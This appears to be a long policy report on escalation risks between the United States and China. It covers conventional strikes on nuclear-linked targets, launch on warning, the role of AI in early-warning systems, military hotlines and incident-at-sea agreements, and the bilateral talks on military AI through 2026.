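Barry Posen, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described this danger in the article *Inadvertent Nuclear War?* (1982) and the book *Inadvertent Escalation* (1992). One of his main worries was the US Navy's Cold War plan for a war in Europe, in which attack submarines would enter the Barents Sea, off northern Russia, and sink Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles.

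The plan's supporters thought the threat would help deter a Soviet attack and make the Soviet navy keep its attack submarines at home to guard the missile submarines, instead of sending them to sink Allied ships. But missile submarines let a country retaliate even after a surprise attack has destroyed its missiles on land, so each one the Americans sank would have left Moscow less able to do so. In *Barry Posen on Risking Escalation and Scrutinizing Plans*, an interview with Filipoff, Posen said that such attacks made the conventional war "the first phase of a counterforce nuclear attack", meaning an attack on the other side's nuclear weapons. He feared that Moscow might use a nuclear weapon to warn the Americans off, an escalation that would have been inadvertent on the American side.

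Timing made the problem worse. Missile submarines are easiest to find as they leave port, so Posen expected the Navy to press for permission to move in during a crisis, before any fighting. He would have kept American submarines further back to guard the routes into the Atlantic. The war never came, and Posen knows of no thorough study of Soviet archives that shows how Moscow would have reacted.

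### Chinese missiles, radars and transmitters

Caitlin Talmadge applied Posen's reasoning to China in *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2017). She uses "conventional counterforce" to mean non-nuclear attacks that destroy or endanger part of a nuclear arsenal. Her testimony to a commission that advises Congress, *The U.S.-China Nuclear Relationship* (2021), discusses the likely targets.

The DF-26 missile can carry a conventional or a nuclear warhead and can reach the American bases on Guam, so American forces would want to destroy its launchers. China uses the same shore-based transmitters to send orders to its attack submarines and its missile submarines, so a strike meant to disrupt orders to the attack submarines would also cut off the missile submarines. Sinking the attack submarines would make the missile submarines they protect easier to sink. Destroying Chinese air-defence radars would protect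 American aircraft but also open a corridor for an attack on Chinese nuclear forces.

Talmadge accepts that any one of these losses might not alarm Beijing, since China also has intercontinental missiles far inland. She worries about the losses taken together, especially because American forces would be trying to blind Chinese commanders, who might not know how much of their arsenal was left.

The missile problem has probably grown since she testified. China then seemed to keep the nuclear and conventional versions of an older missile, the DF-21, in separate brigades, which American planners could at least try to tell apart. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that the DF-26 appears to have completely replaced the DF-21 in the nuclear role, and that one DF-26 brigade reportedly has both nuclear and conventional missions. Talmadge suggests that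 Beijing may mix the two deliberately to deter attacks on the missiles, though she notes that some scholars, including Tong Zhao and Li Bin, see no such strategy.

In *Inadvertent Escalation and the Entanglement of Nuclear Command-and Control Capabilities* (2018), James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace examines the systems that warn of an attack and carry orders to nuclear forces, and shows that the United States is exposed to the same danger. American early-warning satellites detect nuclear attacks but also help defences intercept conventional missiles, so an adversary could attack them purely to get its conventional missiles through. The U.S. Department of Defense judges in *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) that the PLA "almost certainly" plans to attack satellites in a war with the United States.

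Washington might interpret the loss of a warning satellite as preparation for a nuclear strike. Even if it did not, it might fear losing the ability to limit damage from a later nuclear war, because it would need such satellites to find and intercept Chinese missiles. In its 2018 nuclear policy, the United States explicitly threatened to consider using nuclear weapons in response to such attacks. Acton thinks Washington would more likely issue a threat or launch conventional strikes on antisatellite weapons deep inside China. But those strikes could add to Beijing's fears for its own arsenal.

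### From a missile base to a nuclear alert

Suppose the PLA, fighting for Taiwan, has fired DF-26s with conventional warheads at Guam. American aircraft destroy several coastal radars and then attack the brigade that fired the missiles. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that China has about 300 DF-26 launchers and perhaps 100 nuclear warheads for them. If China has spread the nuclear role evenly across the launchers, destroying 30 of them removes about ten that China was counting on for nuclear retaliation. The next night, the US Navy destroys a transmitter that China was using to direct attack submarines towards American carriers.

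All these targets had a conventional purpose, but a campaign to disarm China could begin with the same ones. The strikes fit both explanations about equally well, like the carrier's move in the crisis simulation, so they should not change what Xi already believed about US intentions. They would, however, leave him with less to retaliate with.

Beijing would then have reason to protect its remaining weapons. In a report to a nuclear treaty conference in April 2026, the Chinese government said that under a nuclear threat the Central Military Commission raises the alert level, "thereby deterring the enemy". Crews might drive mobile launchers out of their garrisons while other units brought warheads from storage. The alert would therefore both protect the weapons and send the enemy a warning. It would still be several steps short of a launch, which needs a formal order from the commission.

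American satellites would probably detect some of this activity, which could look much the same whether China was hiding its missiles or preparing to fire them. In the Pentagon's 2014 simulation, American players misread a similar move and sent their own missile submarines to sea. In a real war, commanders might instead want to attack the launchers before they scattered, and doing so would seem to confirm Beijing's fear.

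Acton thinks nuclear threats are more likely than nuclear use at this stage. Talmadge considers the overall risk very low but growing. She suggests that in a limited nuclear strike, China could destroy the air bases used to launch the attacks, or set off a warhead over the open sea as a warning.

Her historical evidence is the 1969 border conflict between China and the Soviet Union. Chinese leaders at first dismissed Moscow's veiled nuclear threats. Then they learned that Soviet officials had privately discussed attack plans with other countries, and three times they believed that a nuclear attack was imminent. They suspected that a plane bringing Soviet negotiators to Beijing was carrying nuclear weapons, and they put their small nuclear force on alert. Moscow had never intended to attack. The case shows how quickly confidence can turn into alarm, but Chinese command was chaotic at the time,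 much about the episode is still unclear, and the crisis ended in talks.

### A larger arsenal, mostly inland

The Pentagon's latest report put China's stockpile in the low 600s of warheads through 2024 and projected more than 1,000 by 2030. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, estimated about 620 in January 2026, up from 600 a year earlier. Even 1,000 would be about a quarter of the current American stockpile, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

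Kristensen and colleagues break the force down roughly as follows.

| Force | Size in 2026 | Exposure to conventional attack |
|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental missiles | 475 launchers, over 400 warheads | New silo fields lie beyond the range of American conventional cruise missiles |
| DF-26 missiles | About 300 launchers, perhaps 100 warheads | Likely targets, because they threaten Guam |
| Missile submarines | Six, with 12 missiles each | Noisy, and dependent on escorts |
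| Bombers | About 20 | Only one publicly known nuclear base |

China stores nearly all its warheads separately from its missiles. SIPRI estimates that it may have deployed up to 34 with operational forces. The Pentagon believes that China has loaded missiles into more than 100 of its 320 new desert silos, but Kristensen and colleagues examined commercial satellite images and found no sign of widespread loading. Even a loaded missile may have no warhead. Kristensen and colleagues also think the purge of the Rocket Force makes Xi less likely to hand warheads to its officers in peacetime.

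The build-up weakens part of Talmadge's argument, because China could lose many DF-26s and all its submarines and still have most of its intercontinental missiles. Kristensen and colleagues suggest that a larger arsenal could make Chinese leaders less anxious about its survival, and so less likely to overreact. But Acton's concern about warning and command systems has become more serious. Silos cannot move, so one way to save their missiles is to launch them before enemy warheads arrive. Doing so depends on radars, satellites and communication links that a conventional war would put at risk.

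### Launching on warning

A government that is sure it could retaliate after a nuclear attack can wait to see whether anything explodes before it responds. If it plans to launch on warning instead, it has to decide before any missile lands, and so risks launching in response to a false alarm.

The Pentagon thinks China is moving towards this ability, which the PLA calls "early warning counterstrike". Chinese satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. A missile from the United States would take about half an hour to arrive. If confirming the alarm, reaching Xi, sending his order and launching China's missiles took ten minutes in all, he would have about 16 minutes to decide. If the incoming missile came from a submarine and took only 15 minutes, he would have about one minute.

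PLA units have practised acting under this kind of pressure. In a November 2021 exercise, a missile battalion learned that an enemy strike would "kill" it in five minutes. The normal procedure was to evacuate, but the battalion's commander ordered an immediate launch. The report of the exercise did not specify whether the unit's missiles were nuclear.

The ability to launch on warning does not prove a policy of doing so. Kristensen and colleagues think the new equipment could equally be meant for dispersing forces and launching quickly after an attack. They add that the United States and Russia have long been able to launch on warning and describe this as stabilising. *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026) finds growing Chinese interest in early warning counterstrike but no change in China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. In *For Better or for Worse* (2019), Acton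 expected China to be more likely to adopt such a posture temporarily in a crisis than to keep it every day. China would then be relying on its warning system just when American forces had most reason to attack that system.

Attacks on radars would also make false alarms harder to dismiss. In the earlier example, one alarm led the trusting government to put the chance of attack at 15% and the suspicious government to put it at 67%. If an independent radar with the same error rates then detected nothing, their estimates would fall to about 2% and 17%. If that radar had already been destroyed, neither government would have that reassurance. Both might become more suspicious, since an enemy planning a nuclear attack would also want to destroy the radar.

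### Would China keep its no-first-use pledge?

China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. If its leaders kept that promise under any conventional attack, the sequence would stop at dispersal and alerts. But Chinese officials have said privately that China reserves the right to respond with nuclear weapons to conventional attacks on its nuclear forces. The Pentagon also thinks Beijing would probably consider first use if defeat over Taiwan gravely threatened the Party's rule. First use for that reason would be deliberate escalation, but American commanders might struggle to tell it from a frightened response to losing missile bases.

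Fiona Cunningham and M. Taylor Fravel read Chinese-language sources for *Dangerous Confidence?* (2019) and, as The World (2019) reported, interviewed 24 members of China's nuclear strategy community. These experts doubted that anyone could control a nuclear war once it began, which should discourage leaders from even limited nuclear use. China's operational doctrine plans only for retaliation. The experts also thought a conventional war with the United States was unlikely to turn nuclear. This is reassuring about their intentions, but leaders who also think nuclear escalation is unlikely may take greater risks at the start of a conventional war.

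In 2015, Dennis Blair, a retired admiral who had commanded American forces in the Pacific, put the odds of a nuclear exchange "somewhere between nil and zero." In Arcanum's *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2018), he complained that Talmadge had ignored the very high threshold for nuclear use. He also described her scenario as one where the United States immediately launches a full-scale air and missile assault.

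Much of the disagreement is about which targets an American president would allow. A campaign limited to ships and aircraft around Taiwan would give Beijing far less reason to fear for its nuclear deterrent, but China could keep hitting Guam with its DF-26 missiles. In the 1980s, Posen advised civilian leaders to read the operational plans themselves, because the danger may lie in target lists they have never seen.

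### Could AI find the missiles and submarines?

In the 1991 Gulf War, American forces failed to find and destroy Iraq's mobile Scud missiles, and many analysts concluded that mobile missiles are nearly impossible to hunt. Talmadge doubts that this would reassure Beijing, because Chinese intercontinental missiles are larger and harder to move unnoticed than Scuds, and the United States has probably watched them more closely in peacetime.

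AI could make mobile missile launchers easier to find. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes drones that watch for launchers over long periods and software that combines their images with other intelligence almost immediately. But a weapon still has to reach the launcher. Suppose analysts need 20 minutes to identify a launcher, a missile needs 30 minutes to get there, and the launcher can drive at 40 kilometres an hour in any direction. By the time the missile arrives, the launcher could be anywhere within about 3,500 square kilometres. If software cuts the analysis to one minute, the area shrinks to about 1,300 square kilometres, still far too large for one conventional warhead to cover. Roads would limit where the launcher could go, and a missile that received updates in flight could follow it. But the attacker would need to do this for many launchers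 at once while China jammed the links and put out decoys.

Beijing could fear such a system even if Washington would never dare to rely on it. Suppose an American attack had a 95% chance of destroying each of 100 mobile launchers, independently of the others. The chance of destroying them all would be less than 1%, so attacking would be very risky for Washington. But Beijing would expect only about five launchers to survive, and American missile defences might stop some of their missiles. Beijing could respond by building more missiles, keeping warheads on them or planning to launch sooner.

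Chinese officers could easily fear American tracking software more than its capabilities warrant, because they cannot inspect it and the Pentagon has little reason to reveal the software's weaknesses.

Tracking submarines with small underwater drones is hard because the sea limits radio communication and the drones have little power for moving or searching. Watching even the narrow passages that Chinese submarines use would take an enormous number of sensors with better batteries, electronics and software. But China's missile submarines are vulnerable even without these advances. Kristensen and colleagues cite an estimate that the first boats of the current class were about 100 times louder than the quietest American and Russian ones. Western military officials say that the United States and its allies already try to follow these Chinese submarines.

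Beijing would therefore probably keep its submarines in protected waters near the coast during a war. Talmadge acknowledges that Beijing may already expect to lose some of them, in which case better tracking would not change its decisions much. AI could matter more for the quieter submarines that China plans to build.

### What Petrov's false alarm proves

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system Oko reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. He reasoned that a real American attack would involve far more missiles, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had apparently caused the satellite false alarm.

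The incident shows that a nuclear warning system can produce a convincing false alarm, and that a person with wider knowledge can catch the mistake. It is unclear whether Petrov alone prevented a war, because he had no authority to launch missiles, and his superiors might also have doubted an attack by five missiles or waited for radar confirmation. Oko did not use machine learning, so the incident is not evidence about modern AI. One officer's good judgement is also little evidence of how often others would do as well.

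Petrov dismissed a warning of five missiles because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with so few. That reasoning would be less useful in a war over Taiwan, where American forces might fire five conventional missiles at a Chinese base on any day, and a Chinese officer would have to work out whether any of them was nuclear. Acton warned in 2019 that early-warning satellites could also detect long-range conventional weapons such as hypersonic gliders. That would make the satellites useful in a conventional battle, and so more likely to be attacked.

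### Software in the warning centre

An AI program for detecting nuclear attacks would have to learn from simulations, because there are no records of real attacks on that scale. It might mistake an unfamiliar conventional missile or a satellite launch for a nuclear attack. An adversary might also feed it false data. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* adds that a government that trusted such a program might employ fewer watch officers, or that automation bias might make officers less willing to do as Petrov did and report a malfunction.

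Fear of losing contact with nuclear forces has led to automation before. The Soviet Union developed a system called Perimeter that, by most accounts, would pass launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not respond. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether Moscow ever fully deployed it. Attacks on Chinese command links could make a similar system more attractive to Beijing, although Beijing is unlikely to adopt one because the Party insists on central control.

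There is also a good case for using AI in warning systems. Faster software could identify a launch sooner, and two extra minutes would be valuable to a leader who has only 16. It could also compare satellite and radar data more thoroughly than a tired officer, and check each alarm against known causes of error, such as the sun angle that apparently caused Oko's false alarm. Distrusting a reliable system also carries a risk, because an officer who ignores a correct report that an alarm is false may pass the alarm on.

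SIPRI's chapter reports that AI already contributes to many nuclear command and communication systems. It assumes that AI is used mainly for maintenance, training and routine monitoring rather than for targeting or launch decisions, but secrecy makes this hard to confirm. The United States promised in 2022 to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to a president's decision on nuclear use, and in 2024 Washington and Beijing both affirmed human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. But a leader with only a few minutes to decide depends on what the warning system reports, whether or not AI helped produce it.

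*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that states confident in their ability to retaliate have less reason to take risks with AI. By that reasoning, China's larger arsenal, which alarms Washington, could make Beijing more willing to keep humans in control of its warning system. If China instead plans to launch its silo missiles before American warheads can reach them, it will want faster software to save as much time as possible.

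## Military hotlines and rules for incidents

Washington and Beijing have a telephone line between their defence ministries, regular talks between naval officers, and written rules for ships and aircraft that meet at sea. Most of these channels were working in late 2026, but Beijing suspended or ignored several in earlier crises. The two governments still disagree about what the channels are for.

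### The Soviet-American model

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships often followed each other closely, and some captains tried to force the other side's ships out of the way. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet ships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed after flying low past an American aircraft carrier. Neither navy wanted such an incident to start a war, and in May 1972 their governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement.

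The agreement required a ship watching another to keep a safe distance. Crews could not aim guns or missiles at the other side's ships in mock attacks, shine searchlights at their bridges or manoeuvre through their formations. Pilots had to approach ships cautiously and could not perform aerobatics over them. The navies also agreed to signal their movements, warn of dangerous exercises several days ahead, report incidents through their naval attachés and meet every year to review complaints.

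Serious incidents between US and Soviet ships became less common after the two countries signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972, and the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones judged it a success in *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* (1985). The usual explanation is that the rules were simple and both navies had ships at risk. Naval officers also ran the annual reviews with little publicity, so they could admit a mistake without conceding a political point. Relations were already improving in 1972, so it is hard to say how much the rules achieved by themselves. But the reviews continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 and after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983.

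The agreement did not settle where ships were allowed to sail. In February 1988 Soviet vessels deliberately bumped two American warships off Crimea, in waters that Moscow claimed and Washington said it had a right to cross. Much of the friction between American and Chinese forces also comes from disputes over where they may operate.

### The channels between Washington and Beijing

The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998 is the oldest of these channels. It only commits the two sides to meet and discuss safety and, unlike the Soviet-American agreement, has no rules for captains. A working group normally meets twice a year, in addition to an annual session. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2026) describes the working group as a forum for "operators", meaning officers from the forces that encounter each other at sea and in the air.

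The defence telephone link, a secure line between the Pentagon and China's defence ministry, opened in 2008. One side must request a call, and the other decides whether to accept, who will speak and when. Kurt Campbell, then the White House's coordinator for Asia, complained in 2021 that hotlines to Beijing had rung for hours in an empty room.

In April 2014 the United States, China and 19 other countries adopted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES). It gives naval crews standard radio phrases and signals, and advises captains to avoid acts that look like the start of an attack, such as using a missile-guidance radar to get a better look at another ship. The code is voluntary and does not cover coast guards or China's fishing militia, even though Beijing is relying more on civilian ships around Taiwan.

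That November the two countries reached two further agreements, as U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *US, China Agree on Military Protocols* (2014) reported. One covers notice of major military activities, such as exercises. The other, the Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior* (2014), builds on CUES and covers encounters between ships and aircraft. In 2015 the two sides added rules for pilots, who are supposed to avoid rude language and unfriendly gestures. Neither agreement is legally binding. The one on notice leaves each side free to decide what to announce, and it did not prevent the unannounced Chinese deployment of early November 2026.

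The newest channel connects the head of American forces in the Pacific, Admiral Paparo, with the PLA's theatre commanders. He held the first call in September 2024 with the commander of the Southern Theatre, which covers the South China Sea. A call to the Eastern Theatre would probably matter more in a crisis over Taiwan.

None of these arrangements includes Taiwan, whose forces encounter the PLA most often. Beijing and Taipei had a hotline between their civilian agencies for cross-strait affairs, but Beijing stopped using it in 2016. The two militaries cannot call each other, so Washington might have to pass messages between them after a fatal collision in the strait.

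### The collision off Hainan in 2001

On 1 April 2001, a Chinese J-8 fighter and an American EP-3 surveillance plane collided about 70 miles from the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died. The damaged EP-3 landed without permission at a Chinese airfield, and China held the crew of 24 for 11 days.

The maritime agreement was three years old when the collision happened, and the South China Morning Post cites the collision as a case that showed the agreement's limits. The agreement provided for meetings, but American officials needed to reach their Chinese counterparts by phone, and they later complained that their first calls had gone unanswered for hours.

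The two sides also gave different accounts of the collision. Beijing said the EP-3 had suddenly turned into the fighter, while the American pilot said his plane had been flying straight on autopilot. Diplomats ended the standoff with a carefully worded letter in which Washington said it was "very sorry" for the Chinese pilot's death and for the landing. The two governments never agreed on who was at fault, which shows that a crisis can end without a shared account of the facts.

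### Suspended talks and a refused call

When Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, Beijing cancelled three sets of military talks: the maritime meetings, the annual defence policy talks and a planned conversation between theatre commanders. The maritime talks did not resume until April 2024, more than two years after the previous session, according to the Vietnamese research site Nghiên cứu Biển Đông.

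In early 2023 a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States. Washington said it was a spy balloon, while Beijing said it was a weather balloon that had blown off course. After an American fighter shot it down on 4 February, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who refused the call. China's defence ministry said the shootdown had spoiled the atmosphere for a conversation.

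That June Beijing also turned down a meeting between Austin and the new defence minister, Li Shangfu. Austin called the decision unfortunate (Yamaguchi, 2023, *US defense secretary calls China's refusal to meet unfortunate*). The United States had sanctioned Li in 2018 over Chinese purchases of Russian weapons, and Beijing wanted it to lift the sanctions before any meeting. The same weekend a Chinese destroyer cut across the path of an American one in the Taiwan Strait, passing about 150 yards away. The Pentagon complained in a report that autumn that Beijing had "denied, canceled or ignored" contacts for much of two years, according to the Macau Daily Times. The Pentagon also counted more than 180 risky intercepts of American aircraft over roughly the same period, more than in the previous ten years.

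Xi and President Joe Biden agreed in November 2023 to restore military contacts, including talks between theatre commanders. Dangerous intercepts stopped and the talks resumed (Robertson, 2024, *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*). Xi probably decided both to resume the talks and to restrain the pilots, and either could have happened without the other, so the talks may not be what made the pilots safer. American officials told Robertson that the talks achieve little directly.

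A year later Beijing again declined a ministers' meeting, this time at a conference in Laos, and blamed American arms sales to Taiwan. An American defence official doubted that this was the real reason, noting that Beijing had given various reasons for breaking off contact in recent years. Nghiên cứu Biển Đông notes that the maritime talks went ahead that month anyway, and concludes that lower-level channels can survive political disputes. The timing weakens this evidence. The talks, held in Qingdao on 6–8 November according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2024), did survive the arms sales of late October, but they took place before Beijing refused the ministers' meeting, a refusal reported on 19 November.

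### Which channels worked in late 2026

Contacts improved after Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025. Hegseth met Dong Jun the next day and said they had agreed to set up channels to "deconflict and deescalate", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US seeks to reboot military channels with China*. By July 2026, Alvaro Smith, the Pentagon official responsible for China, called military communication "stronger than it has been in years" (Stars and Stripes, 2026).

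The maritime talks have kept to their schedule. Officers met in Honolulu in November 2025 (Heraldez, *The United States Indo-Pacific Command hosted representatives from the People's Liberation Army*, 2025) and again in May 2026. They then met in Shanghai, where they reviewed how the rules of behaviour had worked over the past year and agreed on topics for 2027 (Xinhua, *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting*, 2026).

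Officials in a separate working group on crises discussed extra channels and faster ways to communicate when they met in November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). The Pentagon calls the meetings annual, but this was only the fourth since 2020.

| Channel | Who talks | Recent use | Condition in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
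| Maritime consultative agreement | Naval and air force officers | Shanghai, 18–20 November 2026 | Regular |
| Crisis working group | Mid-level defence officials | Washington, 2–3 November 2026 | Active |
| Defence policy talks | Senior defence officials | Washington, 15–16 December 2025 | Active |
| Defence ministers | Hegseth and Dong | Malaysia, 31 October 2025 | Open, but dependent on politics |
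| Theatre commanders | Paparo and a PLA theatre commander | First call in September 2024 | Unclear |
| Defence telephone link | The two defence ministries | Refused call in February 2023 | Available, but unproven in a crisis |

At the September summit the two armed forces also promised to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). They were still negotiating it in mid-November. *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (Церковный, 2026) reported, citing a Hong Kong newspaper's sources, that disagreements inside the US administration were slowing the work, which suggests that Beijing is not always the reluctant side.

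In November, a journalist asked China's defence ministry about reports that Hegseth and the American commander in the Pacific might soon visit. The spokesman replied only that the two sides were coordinating talks "at different levels", according to Xinhua's *【双语】国防部：中美两国防务部门就各层级交流对话保持沟通协调* (2026).

According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, sees the working-level meetings as an attempt to make stability last beyond the two presidents' friendship. The meetings may do that, but the channels have been working during a calm year, which is weak evidence that anyone would answer after a fatal collision.

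### Why calls go unanswered

Part of the explanation is who has the authority to speak. An American defence secretary can call a foreign counterpart within hours of an incident and say that the facts are still coming in. A Chinese general who discusses an incident before the Party's leaders have agreed on a position risks contradicting them. The leaders have to wait for reports from the units involved, and those reports may be incomplete or self-serving. Silence in the first hours may therefore mean only that Beijing has not decided what to say.

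A months-long suspension of military channels reflects a disagreement about what the channels are for. Washington treats them as a safety measure that matters most when relations are bad, while Beijing tends to treat military contact as part of the political relationship, to be earned by good behaviour. The two sides' accounts of the May 2026 maritime meeting illustrate the difference. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command described an effort to reduce "unsafe and unprofessional encounters". The Chinese navy, quoted by Jiang (2026) in *China, US militaries highlight value of good communication*, began with the two presidents' consensus and stressed "equality and respect".

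Beijing also has a reason to distrust safety measures themselves. The United States holds that its forces may patrol and gather intelligence anywhere beyond 12 nautical miles from a coast, while China objects to such surveillance within 200. In Beijing's view, an agreement that makes the patrols safer makes it easier for Washington to continue them. Li Shangfu argued in 2023 that the best way to prevent accidents was for foreign warships and aircraft to stay away.

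The argument is coherent, since people sometimes take more risks when they feel protected. But if closing a channel doubled the danger of each encounter, Beijing would be safer only if Washington then cut encounters by more than half. American patrols continued after August 2022, and Chinese pilots flew closer to them.

Senior American officials quoted by Bresnick believe that Beijing also leaves calls unanswered, and carries out risky manoeuvres, "to coerce a change in lawful U.S. operational activity". He links this to a strand of Chinese military theory that treats a crisis as an opportunity to gain an advantage. The tactic did not stop the patrols, but Beijing may still have benefited, because Washington spent more than a year asking for the talks to resume, which allowed Xi to offer their return at a summit.

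Washington has also let politics affect military contacts, as when Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld restricted contacts with the PLA after the EP-3 collision. Beijing does not reject the channels in principle. A Chinese military expert quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) argued that regular dialogue could reduce miscalculation and that emergency communication could stop an incident from escalating.

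More reliable channels would also make silence more alarming. Suppose Washington puts the chance of a Chinese attack at 10% and calls Beijing, and that an attacking PLA would ignore such a call 80% of the time. If the PLA also ignores 80% of calls when it is not attacking, silence should leave the estimate at 10%. If it normally ignores only 10%, silence should raise the estimate to about 47%. A PLA that usually answered would therefore take a greater risk by not answering, especially if the only reason was that Xi was still deciding what to say.

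### When the person at the other end disappears

Li Shangfu disappeared from public view within three months of refusing to meet Austin. In December 2023, General Brown and General Liu Zhenli reopened contact between the two countries' top officers with a video call. Both have since lost their posts, as has Zhang Youxia, who held a rare meeting with the American national security adviser in 2024.

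With each departure, the other side loses some knowledge. An American general who has spoken to a Chinese officer several times may notice when the officer is reading from a script or seems genuinely surprised, but would have no basis for comparison with a stranger. The purge might also discourage Chinese officers from building such relationships, because an investigator could see a friendly exchange with an American as disloyalty. There is no direct evidence of this, but avoiding such relationships would be a sensible precaution.

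The scheduled meetings have all continued while generals disappeared in the purge, probably because the meetings depend on offices rather than particular people. The Chinese official at the November crisis talks was Senior Colonel Wang Wei, the deputy director of a bureau that handles relations with armed forces in the Americas and Oceania. An official in such a post can arrange a call, but in an emergency he would need to reach someone with the authority to order a frigate to turn around, and the purge has made that harder.

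### Calling about a machine

The balloon incident was an early case in which the side receiving a call might not have known what its own craft had done. American officials later told reporters that the balloon might have been heading for Guam and Hawaii before unusual winds carried it north. Biden said Xi had not known where it was. If so, China's defence minister might have had little reliable information to give Austin even if he had taken the call.

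Autonomous systems make it more likely that officers answering a hotline call will be unable to explain an incident. For example, an American drone boat might lose its radio link east of Taiwan, then turn and ram a Chinese frigate, killing two sailors. If Beijing called the Pentagon, American officers could probably establish within minutes that none of them had ordered an attack. But they would not know whether the cause was a software fault, Chinese jamming or a false identification, because the best evidence would be in the boat's records, and the boat might have sunk or the frigate's crew might have it.

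The worst thing the Pentagon could do on that call would be to guess at the cause. If it blamed a fault and the records later showed that the boat had identified the frigate as a target, Beijing would have good reason to doubt the next explanation. A more useful message would describe what American forces were doing. The Pentagon could say that it had ordered nearby boats to stop. It could also give their positions and accept that the PLA might disable any that kept moving. Washington could lose several boats that way, so the offer would be more convincing than an apology that put nothing at risk.

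A hotline is useful in the hours after a collision, when leaders decide whether to retaliate. It is too slow to prevent the collision itself or any shots a frightened crew fires in the next minute. After the 2001 collision, the US and Chinese governments took 11 days to settle their dispute, and neither attacked the other.

Ship-to-ship radio is faster than a hotline, but with an uncrewed vessel it works only if a remote operator is listening. The existing rules also fit uncrewed vessels poorly. International law usually defines a warship as having a commissioned officer in command and a crew under military discipline, so lawyers could argue over whether rules for warships apply to a drone boat.

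Software might follow some of those rules better than people do. Engineers could prevent an uncrewed boat from pointing a targeting radar at a Chinese ship, and the boat would not act out of anger after a long chase. But the rules leave a "safe distance" to the captain's judgement, and a program needs a specific number. If American engineers chose 500 yards and the PLA regarded anything under 2,000 as a threat, a boat could work as designed and still provoke a Chinese captain to fire.

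Naval officers could discuss such numbers in the maritime talks, as Soviet and American officers once discussed mock attacks and searchlights. The Chinese navy's summary of the Shanghai session lists maritime and air safety but does not mention uncrewed craft. The two governments agreed in September 2026 to set up a separate channel for AI incidents, but a frigate's captain would still need to know whom to radio. As China's navy sails further into the Pacific, its ships will meet more American drones, which should give Beijing a stronger interest in rules that protect both sides.

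## Agreements and proposals on military AI

Washington and Beijing have agreed on very little that would help a naval captain who sees an uncrewed boat turning towards the ship. The clearest commitment on military AI that both governments have published is a sentence from November 2024 about human control over nuclear weapons. In 2026 they added a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, and a senior American official described a broader promise to keep humans involved in military decisions. Researchers have proposed more specific measures, but most would require each armed force to reveal something about its software.

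### The Geneva talks and the Lima statement

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but their delegations were badly matched. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the United States sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign-policy officials.

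The two sides also wanted different things from the talks. Washington treated them as a specialised channel for managing AI risks. Beijing seems to have seen them more as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier talks on climate, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The two governments disagree about military hotlines for a similar reason. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), from Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, called the results of the talks modest.

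In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the 2026 dialogue began, describes this as the only concrete understanding on AI that the two governments had reached.

The promise was easy to make because neither government was known to be planning to let software launch nuclear weapons. It also left "control" undefined, so a president who ordered a launch because a program had wrongly reported an attack would not have broken the promise.

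The Geneva channel ended with the change of administration in Washington. China raised AI as a possible area of cooperation when Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, but nothing had followed by May 2026, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026).

### The dialogue and the incident channel

AI was on the agenda again at the Beijing summit in May 2026. Lawder reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (2026) that the two delegations planned a protocol to keep non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Beijing was interested in such guardrails because the United States was ahead. Trump and Xi also agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the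 U.S* (2026).

The first session took place in New York on 20 September, during trade talks between Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry described it as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations. Xinhua's official report, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), contained one sentence on AI.

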